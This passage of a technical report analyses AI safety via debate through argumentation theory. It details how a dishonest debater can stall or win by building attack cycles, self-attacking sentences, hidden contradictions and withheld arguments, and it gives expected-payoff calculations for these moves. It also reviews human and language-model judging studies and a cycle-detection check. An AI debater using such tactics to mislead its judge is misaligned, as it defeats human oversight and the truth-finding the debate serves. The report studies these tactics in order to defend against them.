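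The quadratic energy model is better behaved, but it can also fail to converge. Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that repeated updating converges whenever each argument has at most one incoming attack or support. With two, the strengths can oscillate forever. Suppose that a and b each attack themselves and support each other, with base strengths of 1 and 0. After one update, both strengths are 0.5. The attack and the support on each argument then cancel out, so the next update returns the strengths to 1 and 0, and the cycle repeats.

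They also proved that, under their basic conditions, no rule that adds up the strengths of attackers and supporters can converge on every graph. Several rules that count only the strongest attacker and supporter do converge on every graph, which gives designers a second reason to consider them.

Another remedy is to let the strengths change continuously instead of in jumps. Each strength moves towards its updated value at a speed proportional to the gap between them. In the last example, a and b then settle at about 0.77 and 0.23. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, found that rules with stronger convergence guarantees tend to move arguments less from their base strengths, and that continuous updating can avoid divergence without this trade-off. In his tutorial from the same year, whether the continuous model converges on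 all cyclic graphs was still an open question, though nobody had found one where it didn't.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a sensible verdict either. Under DF-QuAD with continuous updating, the paradoxical sentence settles at 0.5 and Bob's claim at 0.4, so Bob loses if the threshold is 0.5.

*Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) considers only graphs without cycles, because strengths may be undefined in graphs with them. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) proposes new rules and proves that they converge on some broader classes of cyclic graphs.

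### The eight graphs under every rule

The table gives the verdict on t after Alice's move. "None" means the graph has no extension. Before Alice's remark in Graph 7, t stands alone and the rule accepts it. The last row gives t's final strength under the quadratic energy model. The two debaters' own claims (t, and b in Graph 8) have a base strength of 0.8, and every other argument has 0.5.

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
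|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | accepted | undecided |
| Preferred | undecided | split | undecided | undecided | accepted | rejected | accepted | split |
| Stable | none | split | none | none | accepted | rejected | none | rejected |
| Semi-stable | undecided | split | undecided | undecided | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected |
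| CF2, stage2 | accepted | split | split | split | accepted | rejected | accepted | split |
| Stage | accepted | split | split | split | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Weakly preferred | accepted | split | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected | accepted | split |
| Naive | accepted | split | split | split | split | split | accepted | split |
| Tenability | tenable | tenable | tenable | not tenable | tenable | tenable | tenable | tenable |
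| Quadratic energy | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The numerical rule gives t the same score in Graphs 1 to 4, because t's only attacker settles at about 0.42 whether it attacks itself, faces a contradiction or belongs to a ring. The rule can't distinguish an empty paradox from a real disagreement about passport times unless the judge assigns them different base strengths. But it correctly scores Alice's objections as weak in Graph 5 and strong in Graph 6. In Graph 8, Bali and Alaska both finish at 0.59, and z makes no difference.

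Graph 2 produces a split verdict under every rule in the table that can return several extensions. Newer ways of treating self-defeating arguments don't help here, because Alice's claim about passports doesn't defeat itself.

### Kampik's theorem

The table covers only eight examples, but Kampik proved a more general result about kettle logic, in which a debater needs inconsistent arguments to defeat a claim. He surveyed eleven semantics:

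- grounded, complete, preferred and stable;
- weakly grounded, weakly complete and weakly preferred;
- stage, CF2 and stage2;
- naive.

All except naive semantics are vulnerable to all three variants of kettle logic. The earlier proof from Graph 3 covers the first group. It also covers semi-stable semantics, which he didn't survey, because every semi-stable extension is complete.

Weak admissibility accepts t in Graph 3, so he used Graph 4 for the second group. Weak admissibility still rejects t after the repair that adds an attack from d to c. For the third group, Graph 3 changes the verdict on a safe claim to a split one, and Graph 6 removes t from every extension.

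Naive semantics gives Alice no reason to use inconsistent arguments, because one consistent objection, however bad, already prevents Bob from winning outright. She can never get his claim rejected altogether, because every argument that doesn't attack itself belongs to at least one naive extension. But naive semantics ignores the direction of attacks, which makes it useless for judging debates. If x attacks t and nobody answers, it still allows {t}, and Baumann and colleagues reject it for this reason. It also hurts honest debaters, since the passport exchange gets a split verdict even after Bob has refuted x.

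Kampik's Proposition 9 is wrong as stated. He claims that even in graphs without odd cycles, the ten vulnerable semantics remain vulnerable to credulous kettle logic, where t goes from belonging to every extension to missing from at least one. His proof uses Graph 5, which works for grounded semantics, but t belongs to every preferred, stable, stage, CF2 and weakly preferred extension of that graph, as the table shows.

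For stable semantics, no other finite graph could repair the proof. If Alice's statements produce a stable extension E without t, we can delete her statements outside E. E still attacks everything outside it, so it is still a stable extension without t. Her remaining statements all belong to E, so they don't conflict with one another. She could therefore have kept t out of a stable extension using consistent statements, which the definition of credulous kettle logic rules out. A finite graph without odd cycles always has a stable extension, and its preferred extensions are the same as its stable ones, so the argument also covers preferred semantics on these graphs. In such debates, banning inconsistent statements would never stop Alice from getting a split verdict under either rule, because she could always get one without contradicting herself.

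## What an undecided verdict is worth to the losing debater

Most of Alice's moves leave Bob's claim undecided or split, which is less than a win for her. Whether they are worth making depends on how the designer scores those verdicts and what she could have won by arguing normally.

### When a cycle pays

Let a win count as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as v. Suppose Alice has one turn left and can spend it either on her best ordinary argument or on a cycle. The ordinary argument wins with probability p. The cycle survives with probability q, meaning that the judge records the attacks and Bob fails to break it, and Alice then gets v. If the cycle fails, she loses. Her expected payoff is p from the ordinary argument and qv from the cycle, so the cycle pays when

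qv > p.

If p = 0.1, q = 0.4 and v = 0.5, the cycle is worth 0.2 and the ordinary argument 0.1. These numbers are invented, because nobody appears to have measured q for AI debaters. Alice will probably still lose, but the cycle doubles her expected reward. Bob's expected reward for being right falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

With these values, Bob and the judge would have to stop at least 80% of cycles to keep Alice from gaining by the move. If her case were so bad that p was 0.01, they would have to stop 98%. The move is therefore most tempting to debaters whose claims are clearly wrong, which are the claims debate is supposed to catch. A debater with at least an even chance of winning never gains by trading that chance for a draw worth 0.5, even if the cycle is certain to survive.

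If Alice speaks last, she may be able to argue normally, see whether t is still accepted, and add a cycle only if it is. Her expected payoff is then p + (1 − p)qv, or 0.28 with the same numbers. This is more than p whenever q and v are above zero, so she should always attempt the cycle in that case unless the attempt has a downside.

The value of q depends partly on how much Alice must say, because Bob can use her claims against her. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, give the example of a murder suspect whose ID card turns up near the scene. He says that somebody stole the card, and later that he was at a certain facility at the time of the murder. The facility admits nobody without an ID card, so the prosecutor can use the alibi to refute the theft. Bob gets similar openings if Alice builds her cycle from specific claims about blogs and guidebooks. He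 gets almost none if she says only "Nothing said in this debate can be trusted", although a judge is also more likely to ignore that.

### How much acceptance a claim needs

A rule that returns several extensions needs a further rule for when they disagree on the winner. If the designer picks an extension at random, v is the share of extensions in which Alice wins. That share is 1/2 in Graph 2 and, under CF2, 1/3 in Graph 3 and 2/3 in Graph 4. With q = 0.4, all three cycles are worth more than an ordinary argument with p = 0.1.

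The designer can instead fix how much acceptance a claim needs. Maher's seven conditions, which he calls strategic aims, do this, and Governatori and colleagues compare five of them to legal standards of proof. The last three columns of the table show whether t meets each one under CF2, which accepts t in one of two extensions in Graph 2, two of three in Graph 3 and one of three in Graph 4.

| Aim | What t needs | Similar legal standard | Graph 2 | Graph 3 | Graph 4 |
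|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | some extension accepts it | scintilla of evidence | yes | yes | yes |
| Universal | every extension accepts it | beyond a doubt | no | no | no |
| Unrejected | no extension rejects it | none given | no | no | no |
| Uncontested | some extension accepts it and none rejects it | beyond a reasonable doubt | no | no | no |
| Plurality | more extensions accept it than reject it | none given | no | yes | no |
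| Majority | more extensions accept it than don't | preponderance of the evidence | no | yes | no |
| Supermajority | at least twice as many accept it as don't | clear and convincing evidence | no | yes | no |

The opponent tries to prevent whichever of these the defender needs. If the defender's aim is universal (t is in every extension), Alice has to produce only one extension without t. If it is existential (t is in at least one), she has to remove t from all of them, and none of these three graphs does that under CF2.

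Majority counting gives odd results, though it looks like a fair compromise. Bob survives Graph 3 and loses Graph 4, although Alice uses a three-argument cycle in both. In Graph 2, Bob loses a plain disagreement about passport times because one extension out of two is not a majority.

Alice can also change the count without saying anything new about Bali. Suppose that in Graph 3 she adds "Since Bali is unsuitable, the user should go to Norway" (u) and "Since Bali is unsuitable, the user should go to Iceland" (w). The two recommendations attack each other. Bob's claim contradicts their assumption that Bali is unsuitable, so t → u and t → w, but neither gives a reason to reject t. The CF2 extensions are now {a, t}, {c, t}, {b, u} and {b, w}. The count has gone from two to one in Bob's favour to two all, and adding a third destination in the same way would put him behind.

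This happens even though CF2 satisfies directionality on finite graphs. Directionality fixes which positions on t are possible, but not how many extensions contain each position. A designer could stop this version of the trick by counting positions only on t and the arguments with a chain of attacks leading to t. That would merge {b, u} and {b, w} into a single position and restore Bob's majority.

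### Three ways to score "undecided"

Grounded semantics returns a single extension, so six of the seven aims impose the same requirement, that the extension accept t. An undecided claim meets only the seventh, the unrejected aim. The designer can therefore reject an undecided claim, uphold it, or call the debate a draw.

| If t is undecided | Payoff to the attacker of t | Payoff to its defender | Attacker's expected payoff from a cycle when q = 0.4 |
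|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The claim falls | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The claim stands | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rejecting undecided claims puts the whole burden of proof on Bob. Governatori and colleagues call this an asymmetric game and compare it to a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove its case and the defence only has to prevent that. This rule is the worst choice for an honest defender, because Alice's self-attacking sentence in Graph 1 gives her a full win.

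If undecided claims stand, none of the eight graphs helps Alice under grounded semantics, because none of them gets t rejected. To get t rejected, she has to find an accepted argument against it.

### Under grounded semantics, defeating a claim never takes inconsistent arguments

A rule that lets undecided claims stand would still have a weakness if Alice could use a set of inconsistent arguments to get t rejected outright. Kampik left open whether a debate could avoid kettle logic by using grounded semantics and changing its conclusion only when a claim is strongly rejected, meaning that every extension attacks it. It can, at least when kettle logic is used to defeat a claim. The proof below was derived for this report.

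Let S be the set of arguments that Alice adds, and let G be the grounded extension of the resulting graph. Suppose that G rejects t. Let K be the set of arguments in both S and G, and delete the rest of S from the graph. We claim that K is consistent and that the grounded extension of the smaller graph still rejects t.

1. K is conflict-free, because it is part of G and no member of G attacks another.
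2. The deletion removes only arguments outside G, so every member of G is still in the smaller graph.
3. Let G′ be the grounded extension of the smaller graph. The grounded procedure builds G in stages from the empty set, which is certainly contained in G′.
4. Suppose that everything in G up to some stage is also in G′, and let y be an argument that joins G at the next stage. The arguments already in G attack every attacker of y. Deleting arguments can't give y a new attacker, and the arguments that defend y are still there. So G′ defends y too, and since G′ is complete, it contains y.
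5. Repeating step 4 shows that G′ contains all of G, including the argument that attacks t. So G′ rejects t.

Alice could therefore have said only K and got the same result. If t was accepted before she spoke, K can't be empty, because saying nothing would have left t accepted. Suppose Alice produces two contradictory weather forecasts and an embassy letter refusing the user a visa. If nobody can counter the letter, it defeats Bali by itself and the forecasts add nothing.

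The proof doesn't carry over to preferred semantics, because different extensions can reject t for different reasons. In Graph 6, one extension rejects t because of the July crowds and the other because of the January rain, so Alice needs both statements even though they conflict. The result also assumes that the judge has recorded every contradiction in what Alice says.

### A dishonest defender can stall too

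Now suppose that Bob, who has been honest so far, makes a false claim, f, and that Alice has an objection, h, that he can't answer. Grounded semantics accepts h and rejects f. Bob then says, "Neither Alice's objection nor this remark can be relied on." This adds an argument, s, that attacks both itself and h (s → s and s → h). Both h and f are now undecided, so Bob wins if undecided claims stand.

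This is Graph 1 with one more attack at the end. In the same way, any graph that makes an honest objection undecided rescues the false claim that the objection attacks. Kampik sketches this construction when he remarks that inconsistent arguments could also raise a claim's status. He adds a new argument whose only attacker is the old target.

No fixed default protects both sides against stalling. In a zero-sum game, if an undecided verdict gives the attacker v, it gives the defender 1 − v. Lowering v to discourage a dishonest attacker from stalling therefore raises a dishonest defender's payoff from stalling by the same amount.

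With the earlier numbers, a one-sided default is slightly worse than a draw if dishonest debaters attack and defend equally often. Under a draw, a dishonest debater stalls in either role and expects 0.2. If undecided claims stand, the same debater expects 0.4 from stalling as a defender and 0.1 from ordinary play as an attacker, for an average of 0.25. The average is the same if undecided claims fall. A one-sided default makes more sense when the designer knows which role the dishonest debater will have, or when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

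A one-sided default also doesn't suit a debate between two rival claims. If the Bali and Alaska claims attack each other and both are undecided, accepting both would be contradictory, and rejecting both would leave the debate without a winner.

Governatori and colleagues also define a symmetric game, in which the opponent has to get the contrary of the claim accepted, and a player who can't reverse the verdict on their own turn loses. A last-minute stall doesn't help in this game, because it leaves neither the claim nor its contrary accepted. But Alice can stall in advance. Suppose she gives the passport deadline as her reason for rejecting Bali (x) and adds in the same turn, "Neither Bob's answers about passports nor this remark can be relied on" (s). Nothing attacks x yet, so her case stands. When Bob gives his usual answer about expedited service, s attacks that answer, which becomes undecided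 along with x and t. Bob has failed to restore t, so he loses unless he also has an argument against s.

### Whether any rule makes openness the best strategy

Economists design auctions in which bidders do best by reporting what they think an item is worth. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applied the same idea to debate. The debaters announce their arguments at the same time, and the judge's semantics takes the place of the auction rule. A rule is strategy-proof if every debater does best by revealing exactly the arguments they have, whatever the others do.

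Rahwan and Larson's first model assumed that each debater wants as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, which they wrote with Tohmé, makes the more realistic assumption that each debater cares about a single focal argument. It shows that grounded semantics is not strategy-proof in general.

One example is a chain of four arguments, each attacking the next: α₁ → α₂ → α₃ → α₄. One debater knows α₁ and α₄ and wants α₄ accepted, while two others know α₂ and α₃. If everyone reveals everything, α₁ defeats α₂, so α₃ stands and defeats α₄. If the first debater withholds α₁, α₂ stands and defeats α₃, so α₄ is accepted. The debater gains by hiding a relevant argument, without lying and without any cycle in the graph.

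Hiding arguments can't help a debater under grounded semantics if none of their own arguments leads to their focal argument through an odd number of attacks. If debaters can also make up arguments, Rahwan and colleagues also require that no argument a debater lacks leads to their focal argument through an even number of attacks, since such an argument could defend it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

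A language model that can write new objections will almost always break the condition on made-up arguments. If Alice's focal argument is Alaska (b), any objection (x) she invents against Bali (t) creates a chain of two attacks, x → t → b. In a simple tie between Bali and Alaska, she wins the debate if she invents an objection that Bob can't answer. Before considering lies, Rahwan and colleagues assumed that a verifier could check whether a debater really had each argument and would remove anyone caught inventing one, much as a court discredits a witness who commits perjury.

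We also can't learn much about stalling from these results. In the focal model, a debater gains nothing unless their own argument is accepted, so an undecided verdict between Bali and Alaska is a loss for both. This removes the reward for a stalemate, but it also means the game is no longer zero-sum. Strategy-proofness only means that debaters reveal the arguments they have, so if one of Alice's arguments is a self-attacking sentence, she is being truthful when she states it.

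Debaters have further reasons to hide arguments when the rules allow several extensions. *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, by Pan, Larson and Rahwan, starts with two arguments that attack each other. Any deterministic way of choosing between the two preferred extensions has to favour a particular debater or argument by name. A random choice can be neutral, but debaters can then manipulate the odds. In an example with seven debaters, one wants argument F accepted and also knows argument B. No chain with an odd number of attacks connects B to F, even counting chains that follow attacks backwards. If the debater reveals both arguments, F belongs to one of three preferred extensions. Hiding B leaves only two, one of which contains F, so the debater's chance of winning rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

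The simplest condition Pan and colleagues found that rules this out is that none of a debater's other arguments is connected to the focal argument, in either direction. Hardly any useful debate would satisfy it. They found the same conditions for ideal semantics as for grounded semantics. Random choice among extensions therefore gives honest debaters a reason to withhold true and relevant information, which also leaves the judge worse informed.

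### Stalling by making the verdict hard to compute

A debate can also fail to reach a verdict because the judge can't finish the computation. Maher's results show how the difficulty depends on a player's aim. In his game, each player must end a turn with a graph that meets their aim. A player therefore has to check whether a graph meets the aim and find a set of arguments that would make it do so.

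| Rule and aim for t | Checking the aim | Defender's search for a move | Attacker's search for a spoiling move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, any aim | polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Stable, existential | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable, universal, unrejected or uncontested | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Stable, plurality, majority or supermajority | PP-complete | NPᴾᴾ-complete | NPᴾᴾ-complete |

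Under stable semantics, checking an existential aim is NP-complete, so a yes answer has a short proof. Bob can give it by showing the judge a stable extension that contains t. Checking a universal aim is coNP-complete, so a no answer has a short proof, which Alice can give by showing a stable extension without t. In both cases, the debater can do the hard work of finding the extension, and the judge can easily verify it.

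Counting is harder to delegate. The class PP contains questions such as whether more than half of all possible assignments make a logical formula true. A debater can show the judge a few extensions, but that doesn't prove which side has the majority.

Finding a good move is harder for the attacker if t has to be in only one stable extension, and harder for the defender if t has to be in all of them. The universal aim therefore helps a stalling attacker twice, because she needs only one extension without t and, in the worst case, can find the arguments for it more easily. The gap is larger under preferred semantics. According to Governatori and colleagues, finding a move that gets t into every preferred extension is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, one level higher than for stable extensions, while getting it into at least one is only NP-complete.

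In a short debate, a computer can check every set of arguments. The more practical danger is in deciding whether a statement is a valid attack.

In *Malicious Argumentation*, Denzinger describes a problem he studied with Kuipers in papers from 2010 and 2017. When agents state their arguments in formal logic, they have to check that an opponent's attack doesn't contradict itself and that it does contradict its target. For first-order logic and other expressive logics, these checks are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always finish with the right answer. Real agents stop after a fixed amount of work and use a default answer. A malicious agent can make an argument so complicated that the check always runs out of time, and use it to support a claim that has no support or attack one that has no weakness.

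Alice could win outright, instead of only forcing an undecided verdict, if she hides the contradiction in her self-attacking sentence inside a long derivation. The judge may then record the sentence's attack on t but miss its attack on itself. In that case, t is rejected and Alice gets 1 instead of v, even under a rule that lets undecided claims stand.

The judge could defend against this by rejecting any argument it can't finish checking, but Denzinger objects that this also throws out valid arguments and that an agent who does it will become more and more isolated. As before, either default can favour the wrong debater, because a dishonest attacker can win with complicated nonsense if unchecked attacks count, and an honest debater whose objection really is complicated will lose to a false claim if they don't.

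A language model acting as judge wouldn't run out of time in the same way, because it can always give an answer. It would probably guess instead, and Alice would gain from any complexity that made the guess less accurate. Kuipers and Denzinger worked with formal logics, so applying their result to a language model is an inference.

### Reporting the disagreement instead of scoring it

Some systems don't force a verdict. In *Rashomon Memory*, perspectives attack each other's readings of events, and the system's answer depends on which proposals are in the grounded extension. If all of them are, the system combines them. If only some are, it uses those. If none are, it presents all the proposals as alternatives and explains why each perspective objected to the others.

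A debate system that copied the rule in *Rashomon Memory* would miss many stalls, because it would report a conflict only when the grounded extension is empty. In the holiday debate, Alice's closing sentence leaves t undecided, but the extension still contains Bob's point about expedited service. The system would treat that point as the winner and wouldn't mention that the recommendation itself was in doubt. A debate system should report a conflict whenever t is undecided, regardless of what else the extension contains.

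Handing the question to a person doesn't remove the incentive to stall either. It replaces v with r, the chance that the person sides with Alice, so a cycle helps her when qr > p. If p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, she gains whenever r is above 0.25, and a person who tossed a coin would be as useful to her as a draw. The explanation should lower r when only an empty paradox blocks the verdict, since the person can recognize the paradox and ignore it. It will help less when Alice has built her cycle from plausible claims about passports, because the person may know no more about them than the judge did.

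## How people and language models judge cyclic arguments

A judge who reads a debate and names the winner doesn't compute an extension, so the judge might still reach a verdict when a cycle leaves a formal rule undecided. Experiments with students show how people respond to some cycles. There is less evidence about language models, and most of it comes from graphs without attack cycles.

### Three sources that discredit one another

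Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, asked 130 students in Luxembourg to judge small sets of arguments written in ordinary language. One set concerned a specimen of amylase. Argument B cites an encyclopedia, an institute and a research centre as evidence that the specimen contains an enzyme. The encyclopedia says the institute is not a serious scientific body, the institute says the same of the centre, and the centre's researchers say the encyclopedia is full of errors. These three accusations form a cycle, and each also attacks B by discrediting one of its sources. B attacks argument A, which cites an older encyclopedia as evidence that the specimen contains no enzymes.

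Grounded and preferred semantics leave all five arguments undecided. CF2 picks one of the three accusations in the ring. Each of them removes a source that B needs, so CF2 rejects B and accepts A whichever one it picks.

The 25 students who received this set marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided". They then discussed it in groups of five and answered again on their own. *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts for A and B, the two arguments on which the rules give different verdicts.

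| Answers about A and B | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Matched CF2 | 20 | 28 |
| Undecided, as grounded and preferred semantics predict | 11 | 6 |
| Matched neither | 19 | 16 |

The ring rarely left these students undecided. After discussion, most of them counted it against B. So if Alice attacked Bob's claim with three objections that also discredited one another, the verdict would be undecided under grounded semantics, but a human panel might rule in her favor.

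The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one set of arguments, and some students may have gone along with their group. The researchers also told everyone there was a single correct answer, which may have discouraged "undecided".

Another 60 students judged a claim with one objection and two replies to that objection. The replies contradicted each other, but either would have defeated it. This requires the same reasoning by cases as Graph 5, and grounded semantics again leaves the claim undecided. Cramer (2020) reported in a later talk, *Comparing the cognitive plausibility of abstract argumentation semantics based on empirical studies*, that 83% of the students accepted the claim and 15% were undecided.

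### Twelve graphs about buried treasure

The next experiment used harder graphs. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, asked 61 students to imagine an island whose inhabitants reveal where treasure lies and warn that other islanders can't be trusted. The students saw a drawing of the attacks beside the text. Across 12 graphs and 60 arguments, CF2 predicted 75.46% of their final answers and grounded semantics 74.97%, which was not a significant difference. Preferred semantics predicted 68.42% and semi-stable 62.84%.

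Grounded semantics did much better here than in the first experiment, probably because some students ticked "undecided" at the first sign of doubt. Those students would usually agree with grounded semantics, which leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. The researchers set aside 12 students whose answers were often incoherent. Of the rest, 22 never coherently departed from grounded semantics and 27 did at least once. CF2 predicted 79.75% of the answers from those 27 students, preferred semantics 73.70% and grounded 73.09%. The comparison is slightly unfair to grounded semantics, since the researchers selected these students for disagreeing with it.

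Cramer's talk gives the results for four of the graphs. In each, the target has a single attacker, and at least one member of a cycle attacks that attacker. Grounded semantics leaves the target undecided in all four.

| Cycle | Preferred | CF2 | Students accepting target | Undecided | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arguments attacking each other | accepted | accepted | 55% | 24% | 21% |
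| Ring of three | undecided | accepted | 44% | just over half | 3% |
| Ring of three with one attack running both ways | accepted | split | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| Ring of six | accepted | split | 38% | 45% | 17% |

In the third graph, Tom and Sarah call each other untrustworthy, Ron calls Sarah untrustworthy, and Tom calls Ron untrustworthy. Tom also discredits Ursula, the only person who accuses Vincent. Preferred semantics accepts Tom's statements because he counters his only accuser, Sarah, while neither Ron nor Sarah has an adequate defence. It therefore accepts Vincent's claim, the target, but none of the students did. People may therefore be less likely than preferred semantics to accept a claim merely because its rivals are caught in an odd cycle, which would make them harder to fool with Alice's combination of a rival claim and a self-defeating attack on Bob's claim.

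The ring of six has the same structure as the earlier example in which CF2 gives a split verdict for no good reason. Among the 27 students who didn't follow grounded semantics, 60% accepted the target. The ring was the only graph on which another rule predicted their judgments better than CF2 did.

Another of the twelve graphs is the version of Graph 8 with a ring of three in place of the self-attacking remark. Two islanders accuse each other, and one of them also accuses a member of the ring. Semi-stable semantics makes that islander the winner, because believing that person settles whom to believe in the ring. CF2 leaves the two tied. For the same 27 students, semi-stable semantics predicted the answers about these two islanders no better than CF2, so the extra accusation apparently didn't sway them.

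However, the instructions included an example of two arguments that attack each other and gave "undecided" as the right answer for both. The students might have called this pair undecided only because of that example. The same problem affects the graph in the experiment that matches Graph 2, so these results can't show how an uninstructed judge would handle a plain contradiction.

### Nobody tested the self-attacking sentence

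Neither experiment included an argument that attacks itself, so they provide no evidence about how people would treat Alice's easiest move. The same gap limits the evidence for SCF2, a variant of CF2 that Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, recommend as a model of rational human judgment. SCF2 first deletes every self-attacking argument, and it also avoids CF2's odd treatment of the ring of six. It predicted 80.7% of the 27 students' answers, slightly more than CF2, but the deletion can't have contributed to that result.

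The case for the deletion rests on the principle that removing an argument should not change the extensions if every extension attacks it, because rational people would reject such an argument and so would never raise it in a debate. But a debater rewarded for stalling has a reason to raise it if it changes the verdict. The deletion would still protect Bob in Graph 1, regardless of whether this justification holds.

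### Which attacks people notice

In the 2018 experiment, the students also drew the attacks between the arguments. They drew 64% of the attacks the researchers had intended when working alone, and 80% after discussion.

These figures give a rough estimate of one part of q, the chance that a cycle survives. Graph 3 works as described only if the judge records all four of its attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance of being recorded, a person working alone would record all four about 17% of the time, and a person who had discussed them with others about 41%. Real attacks differ in how easy they are to notice, so these numbers only indicate that a judge will often miss part of a cycle.

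A missed attack can help either debater. In Graph 3 (a → b, b → c, c → a, b → t), Bob wins if the judge misses only c → a or only b → t. If the judge misses only a → b or only b → c, b is accepted and Alice wins outright.

People also tend to see attacks as mutual. Before the 2018 experiment, Cramer and Guillaume tested material from a study that Rahwan, Madakkatel and others had published in 2010. In one item, the first argument is that a car will stop because its battery isn't working, and the second is that the battery must be working because someone changed it today. The designers intended such attacks to run one way, but only 17% of students and 44% of argumentation researchers read them that way. Most saw an attack in each direction. A judge who also saw mutual attacks would turn an ordinary refutation into the stalemate of Graph 2, even if neither debater was trying to stall. Attacks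 on a source's trustworthiness seem easier to read as one-way, so the island experiment used them throughout.

The students' verdicts didn't always follow from the attacks they had drawn. CF2 predicted 72.4% of the final answers when applied to the graph Guillaume and colleagues had intended, but only 63.6% when applied to each student's own drawing. So if a designer computes the verdict from a judge's opinions about individual attacks, the winner may differ from the one the judge would have named.

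### Language models ranking arguments

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* comes closest to a similar test for language models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B read debates as plain text and ranked the arguments by strength. The debates were the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 discussions from the website Debatepedia, with 325 arguments in total. The researchers compared these rankings with those from QuAD, a numerical rule that starts every argument at a strength of 0.5 and adjusts it based on the attacks and supports between arguments.

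Average agreement was only 0.11 for both collections when the models received a simple request, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It rose to 0.46 for Debatepedia and 0.35 for the play when the models received worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. The models also had to list the attacks and supports they had inferred. With the same examples, their Debatepedia lists scored 0.71 on a measure that combines the share of listed links that were correct with the share of real links found. All four models are now well behind the best available, so current judges may do much better.

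None of these graphs contained a cycle, so the results can't show whether a model would stall on one.

In a further test, the researchers shuffled the arguments but kept the links between them, and Llama 3 70B's best score on Debatepedia fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The model had apparently been using the order of the conversation to work out which arguments answered which. Attacks in a debate without cycles can all point back to earlier statements, but a cycle of two or more statements must include at least one attack on a later statement, which a judge that relies on order might miss.

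### Finding cycles with a model or an exact check

A model could also look for cycles before a formal rule computes the verdict. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested whether a model can find structural defects in argument graphs. They took human-drawn graphs of 112 short texts, inserted one defect at a time into the graphs, and had Gemini 3.7 Flash review each graph three times. In 70 cases the defect was a cycle of support, such as two statements that support each other. The model caught 97% of these in all three reviews.

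It was less reliable on correct graphs. It objected to 11 of the 112, and its verdict changed between identical requests for 6.2% of them. A review typically took 2.8 seconds, compared with about a millisecond for an ordinary program that checks the structure exactly. By construction, that program makes neither kind of mistake.

The model objected to 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained exceptions, compared with 5.6% of those without exceptions. It sometimes called an exception "self-defeating" because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. In a debate, a model checking for sentences like Alice's could make the same mistake about an honest objection from Bob.

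The 97% figure is for support cycles, which are circular reasoning, so it doesn't measure how well a model would find the attack cycles in Graphs 1 to 8. The graphs tested were also small, with three to ten nodes, and Bąba and Chudziak cite evidence that models reason less well about larger ones.

An exact check for attack cycles is just as easy as one for support cycles.

1. Delete every argument that nothing attacks, together with the attacks it makes.
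2. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
3. If any arguments remain, the graph contains a cycle.

In the passport exchange, c → x → t, the check deletes c, then x, then t, and finds no cycle. In Graph 3, every argument has an attacker, so the check can't delete anything. The check also detects self-attacks, unlike the cyclicity index used for ArgRE. But it is exact only for recorded attacks, and it can't distinguish a deliberate stall from an honest disagreement about passport times.

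Bąba and Chudziak suggest dividing the work between a program and a language model. The program would check an argument graph's structure and then apply grounded semantics. If the main claim came out undecided or defeated, the program would flag the graph and pass its findings to the model, which would judge whether the graph matched the text. They haven't yet tested the grounded semantics step.

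### Debaters with a reason to stall

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges read real debates between AI models, but the debaters had instructions to follow one coherent line of reasoning throughout, which rules out most of Alice's moves. The judges also had to choose one of two statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, with no option to call the debate undecided. A judge confused by a cycle would have had to guess, and Alice would have won whenever the judge guessed in her favor.

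Discussion helped the students in Luxembourg notice attacks, but it may not help AI judges in the same way. When Carro and colleagues put several copies of one model on a panel, correct judges in the minority gave up their answer more often than incorrect judges in the minority corrected theirs. This happened even when the correct minority had been more confident. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern.

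No one has measured whether debaters trained to win would discover how to build cycles. Training can only reinforce a move that a debater has already tried, so the one-sentence objection in Graph 1 seems much more likely to appear than a ring of three sources. Debaters trained against a weaker AI judge have learned to exploit it, so they could plausibly exploit a formal rule too.

A direct test would be to train two groups of debaters on the same questions, with grounded semantics deciding the winner. An undecided verdict would count as a draw in the first group and leave the claim under attack standing in the second, so only the first group's attackers would gain from cycles. If they produced more cycles than the second group's attackers, particularly when attacking true claims, the reward would be the likely cause. The exact check could count the cycles, but people would still have to read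 a sample of the debates to see how many cycles were honest contradictions.

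## Protocol rules that prevent or penalise cycle-building

Protocol rules can prevent cycles or penalise the debater who builds one. Most of these rules would stop some of Alice's eight moves. They also restrict Bob, and a few would leave Alice better off.

### Letting statements attack only earlier ones

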